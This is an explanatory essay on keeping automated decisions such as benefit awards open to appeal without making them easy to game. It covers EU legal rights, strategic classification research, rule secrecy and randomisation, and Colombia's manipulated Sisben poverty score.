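# Keeping automated decisions open to challenge without making them easy to game

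## What a right to challenge an automated decision exposes

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or almost entirely makes, by applying a procedure to data about a case. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, online platforms to remove posts, and public authorities to award benefits and select households for inspection. The decision subject is the person or organisation the decision is about. The procedure is called the decision rule, and it consists of the criteria, the weight each one carries, and the thresholds that turn the facts of a case into an outcome. The decision boundary is the line between the possible cases that the rule accepts and those it refuses. With a single criterion, such as a minimum income, the boundary is a number. A model with a hundred inputs, trained on past cases, also has a boundary, but the staff who run it may be unable to describe where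 it lies.

A challenge is any request that the decider reconsider a decision, whether it comes as a complaint, an objection or an appeal. Only the decision subject can bring an appeal, and only against a decision already made about them. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes appeal, which opposes a decision as faulty, from recourse, in which a person changes the facts that go into the system and so gets a different result. A borrower who pays off a credit card and applies again has used recourse, because she has changed her finances without claiming that the bank's first decision was wrong.

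Suppose a benefits agency's automated system decides 100,000 applications a year and refuses 10,000, including 1,500 from people who met the conditions. Two thousand of the refused applicants appeal, 500 of them with good grounds, and the staff can review 3,000 cases a year. If the reviewers get every appeal right, the uphold rate (the share of resolved challenges decided in the challenger's favour) is 25 per cent. Even with accurate reviews and spare capacity, 1,000 of the 1,500 wrongful refusals stand, because those applicants never appealed. One in eight of the 8,000 people who did not appeal was entitled to the benefit, compared with one in four of those who did, so the absence of an appeal is weak evidence that a refusal was right.

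The most obvious purpose of a challenge is to correct such errors, but Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly accurate system would need appeals. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the belief, among people subject to a power, that someone exercises it rightfully, and a correct decision whose reasons nobody can follow looks arbitrary to the person who receives it. Abiri's remedy is a credible second look, meaning accessible challenge, impartial review and effective redress. This draws on procedural justice research, which found that people more readily accepted even adverse decisions when the authority explained itself and heard them out. Abiri applies those findings to automated systems by argument, without testing them anew, but Yurrita and colleagues warn that an appeal process designed without regard to what decision subjects need may not improve perceived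 legitimacy.

Their own study shows how broad those needs can be. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, and asked each to imagine that a risk-scoring system had flagged the property as an illegal holiday let. Amsterdam had proposed such a system but had not deployed it. The interviewees wanted to talk the decision through with officials, to get help from the city and from other people in the same position, and to know who was responsible. Because the case was imagined, their answers show what people expect to want, which may differ from what they would do if they were fined.

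A challenge also holds the decider to account. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 real disputes, including the protests by British students that forced the withdrawal of an algorithm for grading A-levels, the school-leaving exams. The students objected to the algorithm itself, so correcting individual grades would not have met their demand. The paper also lists the ways institutions push back: they deny responsibility, play down the harm, restrict the routes of challenge, use opacity as a defence, or delay. The sample consists of well-documented, high-impact cases, so it cannot show how often challenges succeed. But these tactics give a reason to examine an institution's complaint that people are gaming its system before accepting it, because the complaint is also a respectable excuse for avoiding scrutiny.

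### The legal minimum in the European Union

Three EU laws set minimum rights for people affected by automated decisions. Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision rests on a contract or explicit consent, the decision-maker must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. If it rests on a statute, as a benefits agency's usually would, the statute must provide suitable safeguards. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation but not to a review. Under the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the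 decision, subject to exceptions in other law. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, gives the broadest access to a complaints process. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the provision, platforms must accept complaints about their content decisions electronically and free of charge for at least six months, including from people who reported the content. Article 23 of the same law requires platforms, after a warning, to stop handling complaints for a reasonable period from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. *Obligations for providers of online platforms*, a summary by Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, describes this suspension as optional, but the article makes it mandatory.

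The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, left Article 86 unchanged. But the amendment postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk under the Act's Annex III, the list to which Article 86 refers. That list includes systems used for access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. According to a Council of the European Union working document on the draft amendment, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, though Article 86 "may already apply". On that reading, which binds no court, the right has formally been in force since August 2026 but covers no systems before December 2027. For systems already in service by then, the amended Act gives public authorities until 2 August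 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly.

### Learning the rule, manipulating an outcome, overloading the reviewers

A channel open to the people behind the agency's 500 well-founded appeals is open to everyone else too. People can abuse it to learn the decision rule, manipulate the outcome of a case, or overload the reviewers. The harm from each kind of abuse depends a good deal on who commits it.

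Applicants can learn from decisions because each one, along with any reasons given, reveals something about where the boundary between approval and refusal lies. A single applicant has to apply and wait some weeks for that information, and usually has little further use for it. A paid broker with 200 clients a year collects 200 such observations while the clients do the applying and waiting, and can sell the combined findings. An organised group can gather the same information by pooling its refusal letters in an online forum. An AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, can prepare many slightly different applications and compare the answers with very little effort per draft. It cannot so easily produce new applicants, so where the agency verifies identities, that check determines how hard each observation is to obtain. None of this requires lying. The agency cannot simply forbid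 applicants to exchange letters, because that is also how a wrongly refused applicant finds out that others with the same facts were approved. Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees asked for help from fellow decision subjects, which in many cases would take this form.

Manipulation means seeking a result that the merits of the case do not support. An applicant may rearrange her affairs to suit the rule, present evidence selectively, or keep appealing in the hope of a lenient reviewer. If reviewers wrongly accept one groundless appeal in twenty, and each appeal goes to a different reviewer who judges independently, an applicant who appeals ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. She spends time and sometimes money, and risks repayment or prosecution if she states something false. A broker collects a fee and leaves much of that risk with the client. Groups can also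 act on somebody else's case, as when hundreds of accounts report one post so that a platform will take it down, a practice known as brigading. Each member spends a minute on it, and the target bears the loss. An AI agent may also assert things its user never checked, which reduces the effort of making a false claim and makes it less clear who intended it.

Flooding is a rise in the number or complexity of challenges past what the reviewers can handle, whether or not anyone intends it. At the example agency, one refused applicant in five now appeals, and the reviewers would be fully occupied at three in ten. An advice charity could cause flooding by telling people, truthfully, that appeals are free. The recent surge in complaints written with AI is similar. An applicant has to fill in only one form, and a broker who charges by the appeal needs only one template. A group that wants to paralyse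 the agency has to find enough people willing to sign, while an AI agent can routinely file for each of its users. The agency has to spend a reviewer's time on a groundless appeal before it knows that the appeal is groundless.

Suppose 4,000 groundless appeals join the usual 2,000, and the staff take cases in random order. They get through half the cases, including about 250 of the 500 good appeals. At the end of the year, 1,250 wrongful refusals stand instead of 1,000, even though nobody has deceived a reviewer or learned anything about the rule.

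Defences against one abuse can make another worse. When a refusal letter gives no reasons, a broker learns very little from it, but an honest applicant cannot judge whether she has a case, and some such applicants will appeal to find out.

### Gaming, fraud, correction and improvement

Gaming means changing what the rule measures to get a better outcome, without changing what the rule is meant to detect. It is easy to confuse with several other things, some of them entirely proper. Suppose one of the agency's benefits tops up the wages of people in steady part-time work, and the rule requires payslips showing at least sixteen hours a week over four weeks. The agency refuses an applicant whose payslips show fourteen hours. She later sends in four payslips that show sixteen.

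If her employer's payroll software had dropped two hours a week that she worked, and the new payslips are corrected copies for the same four weeks, she has honestly corrected the record and the refusal was an error. If she has since taken on a regular extra shift, that is real improvement, because what the rule was meant to detect has changed. She now qualifies, though the earlier refusal was sound. If she and her employer have moved some of next month's hours into the four weeks that count, after which her hours will drop back, that is gaming, because she is no more in steady work than before even though every figure on the payslips is true. If she never worked the hours and the payslips are false, it is fraud.

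The agency receives nearly the same documents in each case. To tell the cases apart, it needs evidence from outside the application, such as the employer's roster or the payslips for the following two months. It also needs to know what the benefit is for. If the legislature had meant to reward hours worked in any four-week period, bunching shifts would be ordinary compliance, and an official who called it gaming would be adding a condition that isn't in the law. Recourse doesn't separate these cases either. An applicant who is told that sixteen hours would have been enough can follow that advice by working steadily or by bunching her shifts.

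Her motive for writing to the agency can also put the same letter in another category. If she appeals only to find out how many hours would be enough, she is trying to learn the rule. If her union urges every refused member to send the same letter, the appeals may overload the agency, even if each member sincerely believes in the case.

Pi and colleagues distinguish resistance, meaning tactics for getting round a system, from contestation, which puts explicit demands to the people responsible for it. Gaming is mostly a form of resistance. They also describe some communities turning to such tactics, and others to open confrontation, when cooperative routes fail or are missing. They did not measure how often this happens. If it is common, an agency that closes its appeal channel to stop gaming may see more gaming from people who would have preferred to argue their case.

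### Wrongful refusals against gamed acceptances

Whoever designs the appeals channel must balance wrongful refusals that go uncorrected against unjustified acceptances that people obtain by gaming. Suppose the agency starts to send fuller reasons with each refusal. Of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants who used to stay silent, 400 now recognise the mistake and appeal. The same letters show 600 people who do not qualify how to get past the rule. If one wrongful refusal does *w* times as much harm as one unjustified acceptance, the change is worth making when 400*w* is greater than 600, or *w* is greater than 1.5. Most people would put *w* well above 1.5 if a wrongful refusal leaves a family unable to pay its rent and the agency can later recover an overpayment, but far below 1 if the decision is whether to license someone to fly passenger aircraft.

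Review capacity changes the calculation. If three groundless appeals still accompany each good one, the total rises by 1,600 to 3,600, but the staff can review only 3,000. They reach five in six, including 750 of the 900 good appeals. Wrongful refusals left standing then fall only from 1,000 to 750, and fuller reasons are worth giving only if *w* exceeds 2.4. The weight is a judgement about harm that data can't settle, but the other quantities are facts that an agency could try to estimate.

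Routine statistics will not show how many people were wrongly refused and never appealed, because the appeal figures count only those who appeal. They also will not show how many applicants gamed the system, because those who succeed look like any other accepted applicant. In this example, the uphold rate is 25 per cent both before and after the change.

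## Working out which criteria can be gamed

A rule with a hundred inputs may contain only a few that an applicant could usefully alter, so an agency worried about gaming should check each criterion separately. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) point out that nearly every decision relies on proxies, which are recordable facts that stand in for something the decider cannot observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. Gaming exploits the gap between the proxy and what it stands for. Cofone and Strandburg assess each proxy by how closely it tracks what matters, how easily the decision subject can alter it, and whether altering it would produce a wrong decision. A criterion is a problem only if it is a loose proxy, is easy to change, and would mislead the decider once changed.

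A proxy can diverge from what the decision-maker cares about at several points. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime. Its algorithm instead predicts the chance of rearrest, which is easier to count, from features such as past employment and behaviour in prison, drawn from databases that contain mistakes. A prisoner can behave better, and might occasionally manage to falsify an entry, but she cannot change the board's choice of rearrest as a stand-in for violence. The mismatch between rearrest and violence is the designer's error, and it complicates the question about wrong decisions. Suppose the algorithm marks down a harmless prisoner because police make many arrests where she lives. If she misleads it, she gets the decision she should have had.

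### Five criteria at the example agency

Suppose the example agency also pays a rent supplement to people over 66 with low incomes and little savings. Its model uses five criteria, two of which come from patterns in old cases. Applicants with many bank accounts more often had savings they had not mentioned, and vaguely worded applications more often turned out to be unfounded.

| Criterion | How closely it tracks what matters | Cost of altering it | Decision after the change |
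|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Exactly, because the law itself sets the age | Prohibitive, because the civil register holds the date of birth | Does not arise |
| Declared income | Closely if tax records confirm it, loosely if the agency takes the applicant's word | Almost nothing for a false figure that nobody checks | Wrong, unless her income really fell |
| Rent | Closely, because the supplement exists to help with it | High for most tenants, low for someone who rents from a relative | Wrong if the increase exists only on paper |
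| Number of bank accounts | Loosely | An hour's errand | Wrong if she still has the savings, right if she never had any |
| Wording | Very loosely | Almost nothing | Wrong for the ineligible, right for an entitled person who writes badly |

Age needs no protection against gaming because people cannot change it. But a criterion that people cannot change may still be a bad one. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer that prefers tall applicants for a job restocking shelves. A short applicant who learns of this cannot make herself taller, but she can point out that the lower shelves need restocking too.

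Verifying declared income matters more than concealing that it counts. Applicants already know it counts because the form asks for it, so confirming this helps them little. Only a small group, people who rent from relatives, can game the rent criterion, and the agency can ask them for bank records that show the payments.

The agency should replace the number of bank accounts with something closer to its real concern, such as the total balance across all accounts. Cofone and Strandburg similarly recommend that a software company that screens job applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines use grades in software engineering instead, because anyone can subscribe but good grades are hard to get without learning the subject. The wording score can't be fixed. A signal carries information only if it is easier to produce for people who have the quality in question than for people who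 lack it, and a well-written paragraph from a broker's template is equally easy for everyone to copy. Once all applicants use the template, the score no longer distinguishes between them.

Criteria that each look easy to game may still do little harm together. If closing accounts gains two points and better wording gains one, an applicant who fell eight points short would still be refused after doing both. The agency can test this on last year's refusals by setting every easily altered criterion to its most favourable value and counting how many of the 10,000 cases would then pass. That count is the most that could have passed through easy changes alone, and it includes some applicants who were entitled anyway. Cofone and Strandburg expect complex models to be hard to game because an applicant would have to understand how the features combine and then change several together. Their argument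 is stronger for an applicant working alone than for a broker who has seen 200 results.

Someone other than the system's owner should check the answers because, as Cofone and Strandburg note, a decision-maker whose rule relies on weak proxies has a motive to exaggerate the danger of gaming.

### Moves and countermoves

The answers also go out of date, because both sides adapt. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, sort decision subjects' tactics into four moves. A police guide to spotting drug couriers on American highways illustrates three of them. It told officers to look for signs such as a lone driver with a single key on the ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. Couriers who learn this can take roads without patrols (avoidance), or clean out the car and carry more keys (altered conduct). Their gang can send out innocent drivers with single keys and plenty of litter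 to waste police searches (obfuscation). The fourth move, altered input, means falsifying what the rule records, as when an applicant understates her income on a form.

Cofone and Strandburg consider this list and conclude that altered conduct is the main worry. They argue that avoidance and obfuscation have little use outside law enforcement, since people who want a loan or a benefit must apply for it, and that decision-makers can usually counter altered input by getting their data from third parties. Third-party data is less help to a benefits agency, which may have only the applicant to ask about cash earnings or who lives in the household. Both papers rely on examples, and neither measures how often any of the moves occurs.

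Deciders can respond to gaming by collecting more data, adding criteria or some randomness, changing the model often, relying on facts that people cannot easily change, or hiding the rule. Bambauer and Zarsky show that these measures shift errors onto different people as well as reducing them. If the agency stops using bank accounts and uses postcode and former occupation instead, the gaming stops, but the mistakes fall on people from poor districts and manual jobs. Frequent changes to the model make it more expensive to keep up, which favours the gamers with the most resources. Even if the gaming and the responses to it cancel out and leave accuracy where it began, both sides have spent time and money.

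### Gaming as a form of contestation

*The Right to Game AI-Systems* (van den Boom, 2025) argues that gaming automated systems in insurance, health and welfare is a legitimate and necessary act of resistance, rather than something to prevent, as the discussion so far has treated it, because the systems are opaque and the people subject to them have so little power. The paper offers the right to game as a speculative design, meant to change how people think about gaming, and does not claim that the law already contains it. Van den Boom also links gaming to ethical hacking, in which outsiders probe a system to expose its faults. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* recounts real cases from Bonini and Treré's research on gig workers, in which couriers in Mexico and China logged out of their apps together and DoorDash drivers in the United States coordinated their refusals of orders.

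Part of this argument is sound, and Cofone and Strandburg's question about wrong decisions already allows for it. They give the example of job applicants who change their names to get past a model that has learned racial bias from earlier hiring. Those applicants correct the model's error by deceiving it. The same is true of a pensioner who is entitled to benefits but closes a bank account because the agency's model wrongly infers that she has hidden savings, especially if nobody answers her appeal.

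A general right is harder to defend, because people who do not qualify would hold it too, and would often be better at using it. Gaming takes information, time and money, and as Bambauer and Zarsky point out, some people will not do it on principle. Those who don't game lose out to those who do. If the rent supplement has funds for 1,000 awards and 100 ineligible applicants game their way in, 100 eligible people go without. Bambauer and Zarsky concede that slack in a system sometimes helps the poor, comparing it to the biblical rule that farmers must leave dropped crops for the hungry to gather. But slack is an unreliable way to help them, because it benefits whoever gets to it first. Successful gaming also leaves the bad criterion in place for the next applicant. The drivers' coordinated refusals were different, because the company could see them and had to respond. If a pensioner quietly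 closes an account, the agency doesn't learn that the criterion is faulty, whereas her appeal would at least put it in front of a reviewer.

### The strategic classification game

Going through the criteria shows where a rule is weak, but not how strict the rule should be once applicants respond to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models that problem as a game between a designer (Jury) and a decision subject (Contestant).

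Jury publishes a rule *f*, which labels every possible set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). Contestant starts with features *x* and may change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant picks the *y* that makes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*) as large as possible. Acceptance raises the label from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so a Contestant who would be refused changes features only if *c*(*x*, *y*) is less than 2 for some acceptable *y*. Jury wants the rule whose labels, after Contestant has responded, most often match *h*(*x*), the correct label for the original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player commits to a strategy and the other responds.

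Suppose an agency judges applicants by a single score. People with 60 or more are qualified, and the pass mark is 60. Acceptance is worth 10 to an applicant, and each point she adds to her score takes away 1, through fees, paperwork or rearranged affairs. In this example, she raises her score to 60 whenever she would at least break even. (In Hardt and colleagues' model, an applicant who would only break even stays put, so someone starting at exactly 50 would not pass.) Someone with 55 loses 5 by moving to 60 and comes out 5 ahead, while someone with 50 breaks even. Everybody from 50 up can therefore pass, including the unqualified people between 50 and 59.

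The agency can anticipate this and raise the mark to 70. An applicant with 59 would then need 11 more points, but acceptance is only worth raising her score by 10, so she doesn't try and the agency refuses her. An applicant with 60 needs 10 more points, so she raises her score and passes. The rule again accepts all the qualified applicants and no others, but those who start between 60 and 69 have to raise their scores to get an acceptance they already deserved.

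The calculation works because the agency knows the cost per point. Hardt and colleagues also assume a known cost function. They prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples if the cost is "separable", meaning that it equals one function of the new features minus another function of the old ones, or zero if that difference is negative. The single-score case is separable. For cost functions in general, they prove that no efficient algorithm can reliably come close to the best rule if P differs from NP, as is widely believed in computer science. They also tested the method on data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a modest amount of gaming and the cost function was partly wrong. However, the costs were estimates of what a spammer would lose by changing a message, for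 example by removing the malicious link that was its purpose.

### What the stricter mark costs qualified applicants

Suppose 100 people start at each whole mark from 0 to 100. With the pass mark at 60, the agency wrongly accepts 1,000 people, who pay a total of 5,500 to get in. Raising the mark to 65 cuts wrongful acceptances to 500 but makes qualified applicants pay 1,500. Raising it to 70 eliminates the remaining 500 wrongful acceptances, but the qualified people between 60 and 69 then pay the full 5,500, which is 4,000 more than qualified applicants pay at 65.

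In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) define the social burden of a rule as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. They prove that, in their model, this burden rises whenever an institution makes its rule more accurate against gaming. Hardt and colleagues' measure of success leaves out this burden because it depends only on whether the decisions are correct.

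Even the accuracy depends on qualified people paying to raise their scores. If one in five of the 1,000 applicants between 60 and 69 thinks this is dishonest, or doesn't know it's necessary, the agency wrongly refuses 200 people at a mark of 70. If a drafting tool halves the cost of a point, applicants can gain twenty points, and everyone who starts at 50 or above passes a mark of 70. The agency then has to raise the mark to 80 to restore accuracy. Qualified people pay 10,500 in total, nearly twice as much as before, although each point costs half as much.

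The cost per point will also differ from person to person. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied two groups, one of which faces higher costs for the same change. Suppose half of the applicants at each mark have no adviser and face a cost of 2 per point, so they can raise their marks by only five points. At a pass mark of 70, the agency wrongly refuses the 250 of them who start between 60 and 64. At 65, it judges them correctly but wrongly accepts 250 people from the group with advisers. At pass marks in between, it makes both errors. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in general. The rule that serves the designer best accepts some unqualified members of the advantaged group and refuses some qualified members of the other.

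Their paper shows that an obvious remedy, subsidising advice for the disadvantaged group, can leave both groups worse off. In the example, an agency that cares most about wrongful refusals sets the pass mark at 65 while costs are unequal. If it then funds advisers so that everyone pays 1 per point, it can raise the mark to 70 and make no errors. A qualified applicant from the subsidised group who starts at 64 used to pay 2 and now pays 6. One who starts at 67 used to pay nothing and now pays 3. Nobody in either group gains. An agency that funds advice to help applicants should therefore keep the pass mark where it was.

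### Rewarding real improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge every decision by the features people had at the start, so in their model changing a feature never makes anyone better qualified. That fits their example of parents who fill an attic with unread books because a school treats the number of books at home as a sign of promise. It fits other cases badly, and experts can disagree about which ones. Bambauer and Zarsky say that people who start using credit cards and paying them off before applying for a mortgage are gaming the system, because doing so does not make them more responsible. Cofone and Strandburg see genuine improvement in a loan applicant who pays her debts on time after learning that it affects her score. The two pairs disagree about whether the habit makes a person more likely to repay, which is a factual question.

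*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey, divides research on how people respond to automated decisions into work on robustness to gaming, on fairness, and on improvement and its causes. In the last group, *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) shows that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires working out cause and effect. A lender's past cases may show that people with a certain feature repay their loans, but not whether acquiring the feature makes someone more likely to repay. To find out, the lender would need something like a trial in which it encourages some borrowers to change the feature and then follows what happens to them.

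Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, took the causes as known and asked which rules encourage the right kind of effort. A student can raise an exam mark by studying or by cheating, and the designer sees only the marks. Changing the weights on exams and homework can make studying the better choice, but no weighting will help if cheating raises every mark just as much for less effort. They also found that whenever some rule that rewards higher marks can encourage a given mix of efforts, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

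In the single-score example, suppose the pass mark stays at 60, and each point takes 1.5 units of effort to gain through real improvement but only 1 through gaming. An applicant who starts at 55 will game, because that takes 5 units instead of 7.5. If the agency verifies the gameable criteria, or gives them less weight, so that gaming takes 2 units per point, she will improve instead. Everyone who starts at 54 or above then ends up qualified and passes. No one is wrongly accepted, and the people between 60 and 69, who had to spend effort when the mark went up to 70, spend none.

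The wage top-up for people in steady part-time work could use a rule of this sort. The top-up requires sixteen hours a week over four weeks, so a person who works fourteen need only move eight hours of work forward from the following month. If the agency averaged over 26 weeks, she would have to move 52 hours, while someone who had really taken on two more hours a week would meet the condition just by continuing. The drawback is that a person who has only recently started working more must wait months to qualify.

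Benefits based on need fit this approach less well. A person can better qualify for the rent supplement only by becoming poorer, which no agency wants to encourage. For such benefits, the designer has to rely on criteria that closely track need and on records kept by someone other than the applicant.

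## Deciding whether to keep the rule secret

Once a designer has replaced the weakest criteria, they must decide how much of the remaining rule to disclose. Fraud investigators and tax authorities usually want to keep it secret, especially the part that picks out cases to check. If businesses knew that a tax office looks closely at anyone who claims more than 30 per cent of turnover as expenses, those who pad their expenses would stop at 29, and the office would spend its time on honest firms with high costs. For this reason, American law lets the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, withhold the standards it uses to select tax returns for audit if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. Agencies that pay benefits to poor households reason similarly. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports that governments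 that judge poverty from a household's possessions let people see the questions but almost always hide the formula that turns the answers into a decision.

The argument for keeping the rule secret assumes that people who would game the rule won't learn it, and that honest people lose nothing by not knowing it. Both assumptions are questionable.

### How secrecy affects accuracy

The models of gaming described so far take it for granted that applicants know the rule. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, dropped that assumption. In their model, an applicant sees some past cases and their outcomes, forms an estimate *f̂* of the real rule *f*, and responds to her estimate. They define the price of opacity as

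err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Secrecy makes the decisions less accurate if the decider gets a larger share of people wrong when they respond to their own estimates of the rule than when they respond to the published rule.

In the earlier example of the single-score agency, people with 60 or more qualify, applicants will raise their scores by up to ten points, and 100 people start at each mark from 0 to 100. With a public pass mark of 70, the agency makes no errors. If it keeps that mark secret and applicants believe it is 69, those who start between 59 and 68 raise their scores to 69, and those who start at 69 do nothing. The agency refuses them all, including 1,000 qualified people, who make up about 10 per cent of the population. The applicants' estimate is only one point too low and, applied to starting scores, it misclassifies only the 100 people at 69.

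An estimate that is too high does less harm than one that is too low. If applicants believe the mark is 71, everyone who starts at 61 or above still passes, and only the 100 people at 60 give up. Cautious applicants might therefore aim a few points above their estimate. But if they believe the mark is 69 and aim for 72 to be safe, people at 60 and 61 don't try because the target is too far away.

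Secrecy can also improve accuracy, for example when an agency has made no allowance for gaming. If the pass mark is publicly set at 60, the 1,000 unqualified people who score between 50 and 59 all raise their scores to 60 and pass. If the mark is secret and they believe it is 59, they stop at 59 and the agency refuses them, while qualified people pass without doing anything. The price of opacity is then about minus 10 per cent.

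Ghalme and colleagues prove that, if the rule itself stays the same, keeping it secret can change a person's outcome only from acceptance to refusal. Someone who knows the rule can get accepted whenever that is worth the effort, while someone who is guessing may fall short or give up. Secrecy therefore helps only by keeping out unqualified people, and it makes decisions less accurate when the people it turns away are qualified.

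Secrecy must increase the total number of errors (a positive "price of opacity") if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose secrecy changes 8 per cent of outcomes, and the published rule gets 3 per cent wrong. At most 3 per cent can be corrections, so at least 5 per cent are new errors. Secrecy can therefore do little to improve a rule that works well when published. An agency that says secrecy is essential is admitting that its rule would let in many unqualified people if they knew it.

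Ghalme and colleagues also ran simulations with records of 20,222 loan requests on Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. The simulated applicants could change six features, such as their available credit and their total number of credit inquiries. When each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, secrecy reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points, and roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed a published rule were refused. When each had seen 4,096 decisions, secrecy still reduced accuracy by about four points.

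Prosper's records also showed which users knew each other, so the researchers could simulate applicants who learned from their contacts. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her original details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused too. In these simulations, "qualified" means that Prosper had given the loan request a good risk grade, not that the applicant had repaid a loan. Real applicants may respond less mechanically, and the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but people with few contacts will generally have less to learn from.

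### Secret rules that keep changing

Revising a secret rule creates a further problem, because applicants who cannot see the current version go by earlier ones. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker who handles applicants one at a time and learns from its mistakes. In their model, applicants respond to a weighted average of all past rules, in which each rule counts γ (gamma) times as much as the one that came after it. γ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how long applicants remember old rules. When it is close to 0, they respond almost only to the latest rule they know of, and when it is close to 1, they give all past rules almost equal weight.

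A mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes a learning method can make, whatever the sequence of applicants. Shao and colleagues prove that secrecy can multiply the best achievable bound by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9.

Suppose an agency has long accepted an employer's letter as proof of working hours, finds the letters unreliable, and switches to payslips. Each applicant sends one document or the other. If the agency keeps the switch secret and γ is 0.9, the weighted average still favours letters for the first seven applicants after the switch, so the agency refuses the qualified ones for sending the wrong document, even though its new rule is correct. If it had announced the change, the first of them would have sent a payslip.

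Secrecy also makes it harder for the agency to learn about its applicants. In the standard model, people who know they cannot pass leave their features alone, so a refused application shows their real features. People who misread a secret rule may change their features and still be refused, and the agency can't tell what their original features were. In some cases, this multiplies the bound on the agency's mistakes while learning by the number of different original features that people could have changed into the same final ones.

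These worst-case results apply to learning methods that do not use chance, and they assume that some available rule would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it. When the agency has only a few rules to choose from, a cautious method can limit the damage. Even so, the results count against combining two popular defences, hiding a rule and changing it often. The combination may confuse people trying to game the rule, but it also leaves honest applicants complying with an outdated version.

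### Randomness that everyone knows about

An agency can also make its rule hard to exploit by openly making it partly random. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) showed that when a decision depends on a single feature, a published rule that gives each person a probability of acceptance can be more accurate than a fixed threshold, and can spare people the effort of gaming it.

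In the single-score example, the agency could publish a scale on which 55 points gives a 5 per cent chance of acceptance and each further point adds nine percentage points. A score of 60 then gives a 50 per cent chance, and 66 or more guarantees acceptance. Since acceptance is worth 10, an extra point is worth at most 0.9 to an applicant but costs her 1, so nobody tries to raise her score. On average, the agency wrongly accepts 115 people and wrongly refuses 165. With a fixed public mark of 65, it would wrongly accept 500 people, and qualified applicants would incur costs of 1,500. With a mark of 70, it would make no errors, but those costs would rise to 5,500.

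Gaming is worthwhile when a small change moves someone from certain refusal to certain acceptance, and a sliding scale of acceptance probabilities removes that jump. However, some people who meet every legal condition would then have to be told that they lost a lottery. Podimata notes that randomised rules can be legally problematic, which is probably reason enough not to use them for a benefit people have a legal right to.

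The agency can still use chance to choose which claims to check. If a claimant gains 900 by hiding income and the agency checks a random quarter of all claims, she has a three-in-four chance of keeping the money. A penalty of more than 2,700 on top of repayment would therefore make cheating lose her money on average, even if the agency publishes the rate. If the agency instead secretly checked the quarter of claimants with the most bank accounts, anyone who found out could close an account to avoid being checked.

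The timing of the draw also matters. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares two deciders who learn from successive cases. One announces the odds and draws the rule after applicants have responded. The other draws first and lets each applicant see the rule that will apply to her. Only the second can guarantee that, over time, its average number of mistakes per case falls to that of the best fixed rule. The random draw protects it against anyone who can choose which cases come next, such as a broker who sends in the clients most likely to expose a weakness. It gains nothing by also hiding the result from applicants.

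### What happened in the field

In Colombia, officials began to manipulate a poverty score soon after they learned the formula. From the mid-1990s, municipalities interviewed families door to door and entered their answers in a census called Sisben, which scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 on housing, utilities, education, income and household composition. An urban family scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

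In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million urban residents. From 1998, far more people scored just below the threshold than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Household surveys that did not affect benefits showed no such gap. They also identified about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same place and month. Of these people, 97 per cent scored below the threshold and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded 45,000 interviews on a single day, with people from different neighbourhoods who all scored exactly 31.

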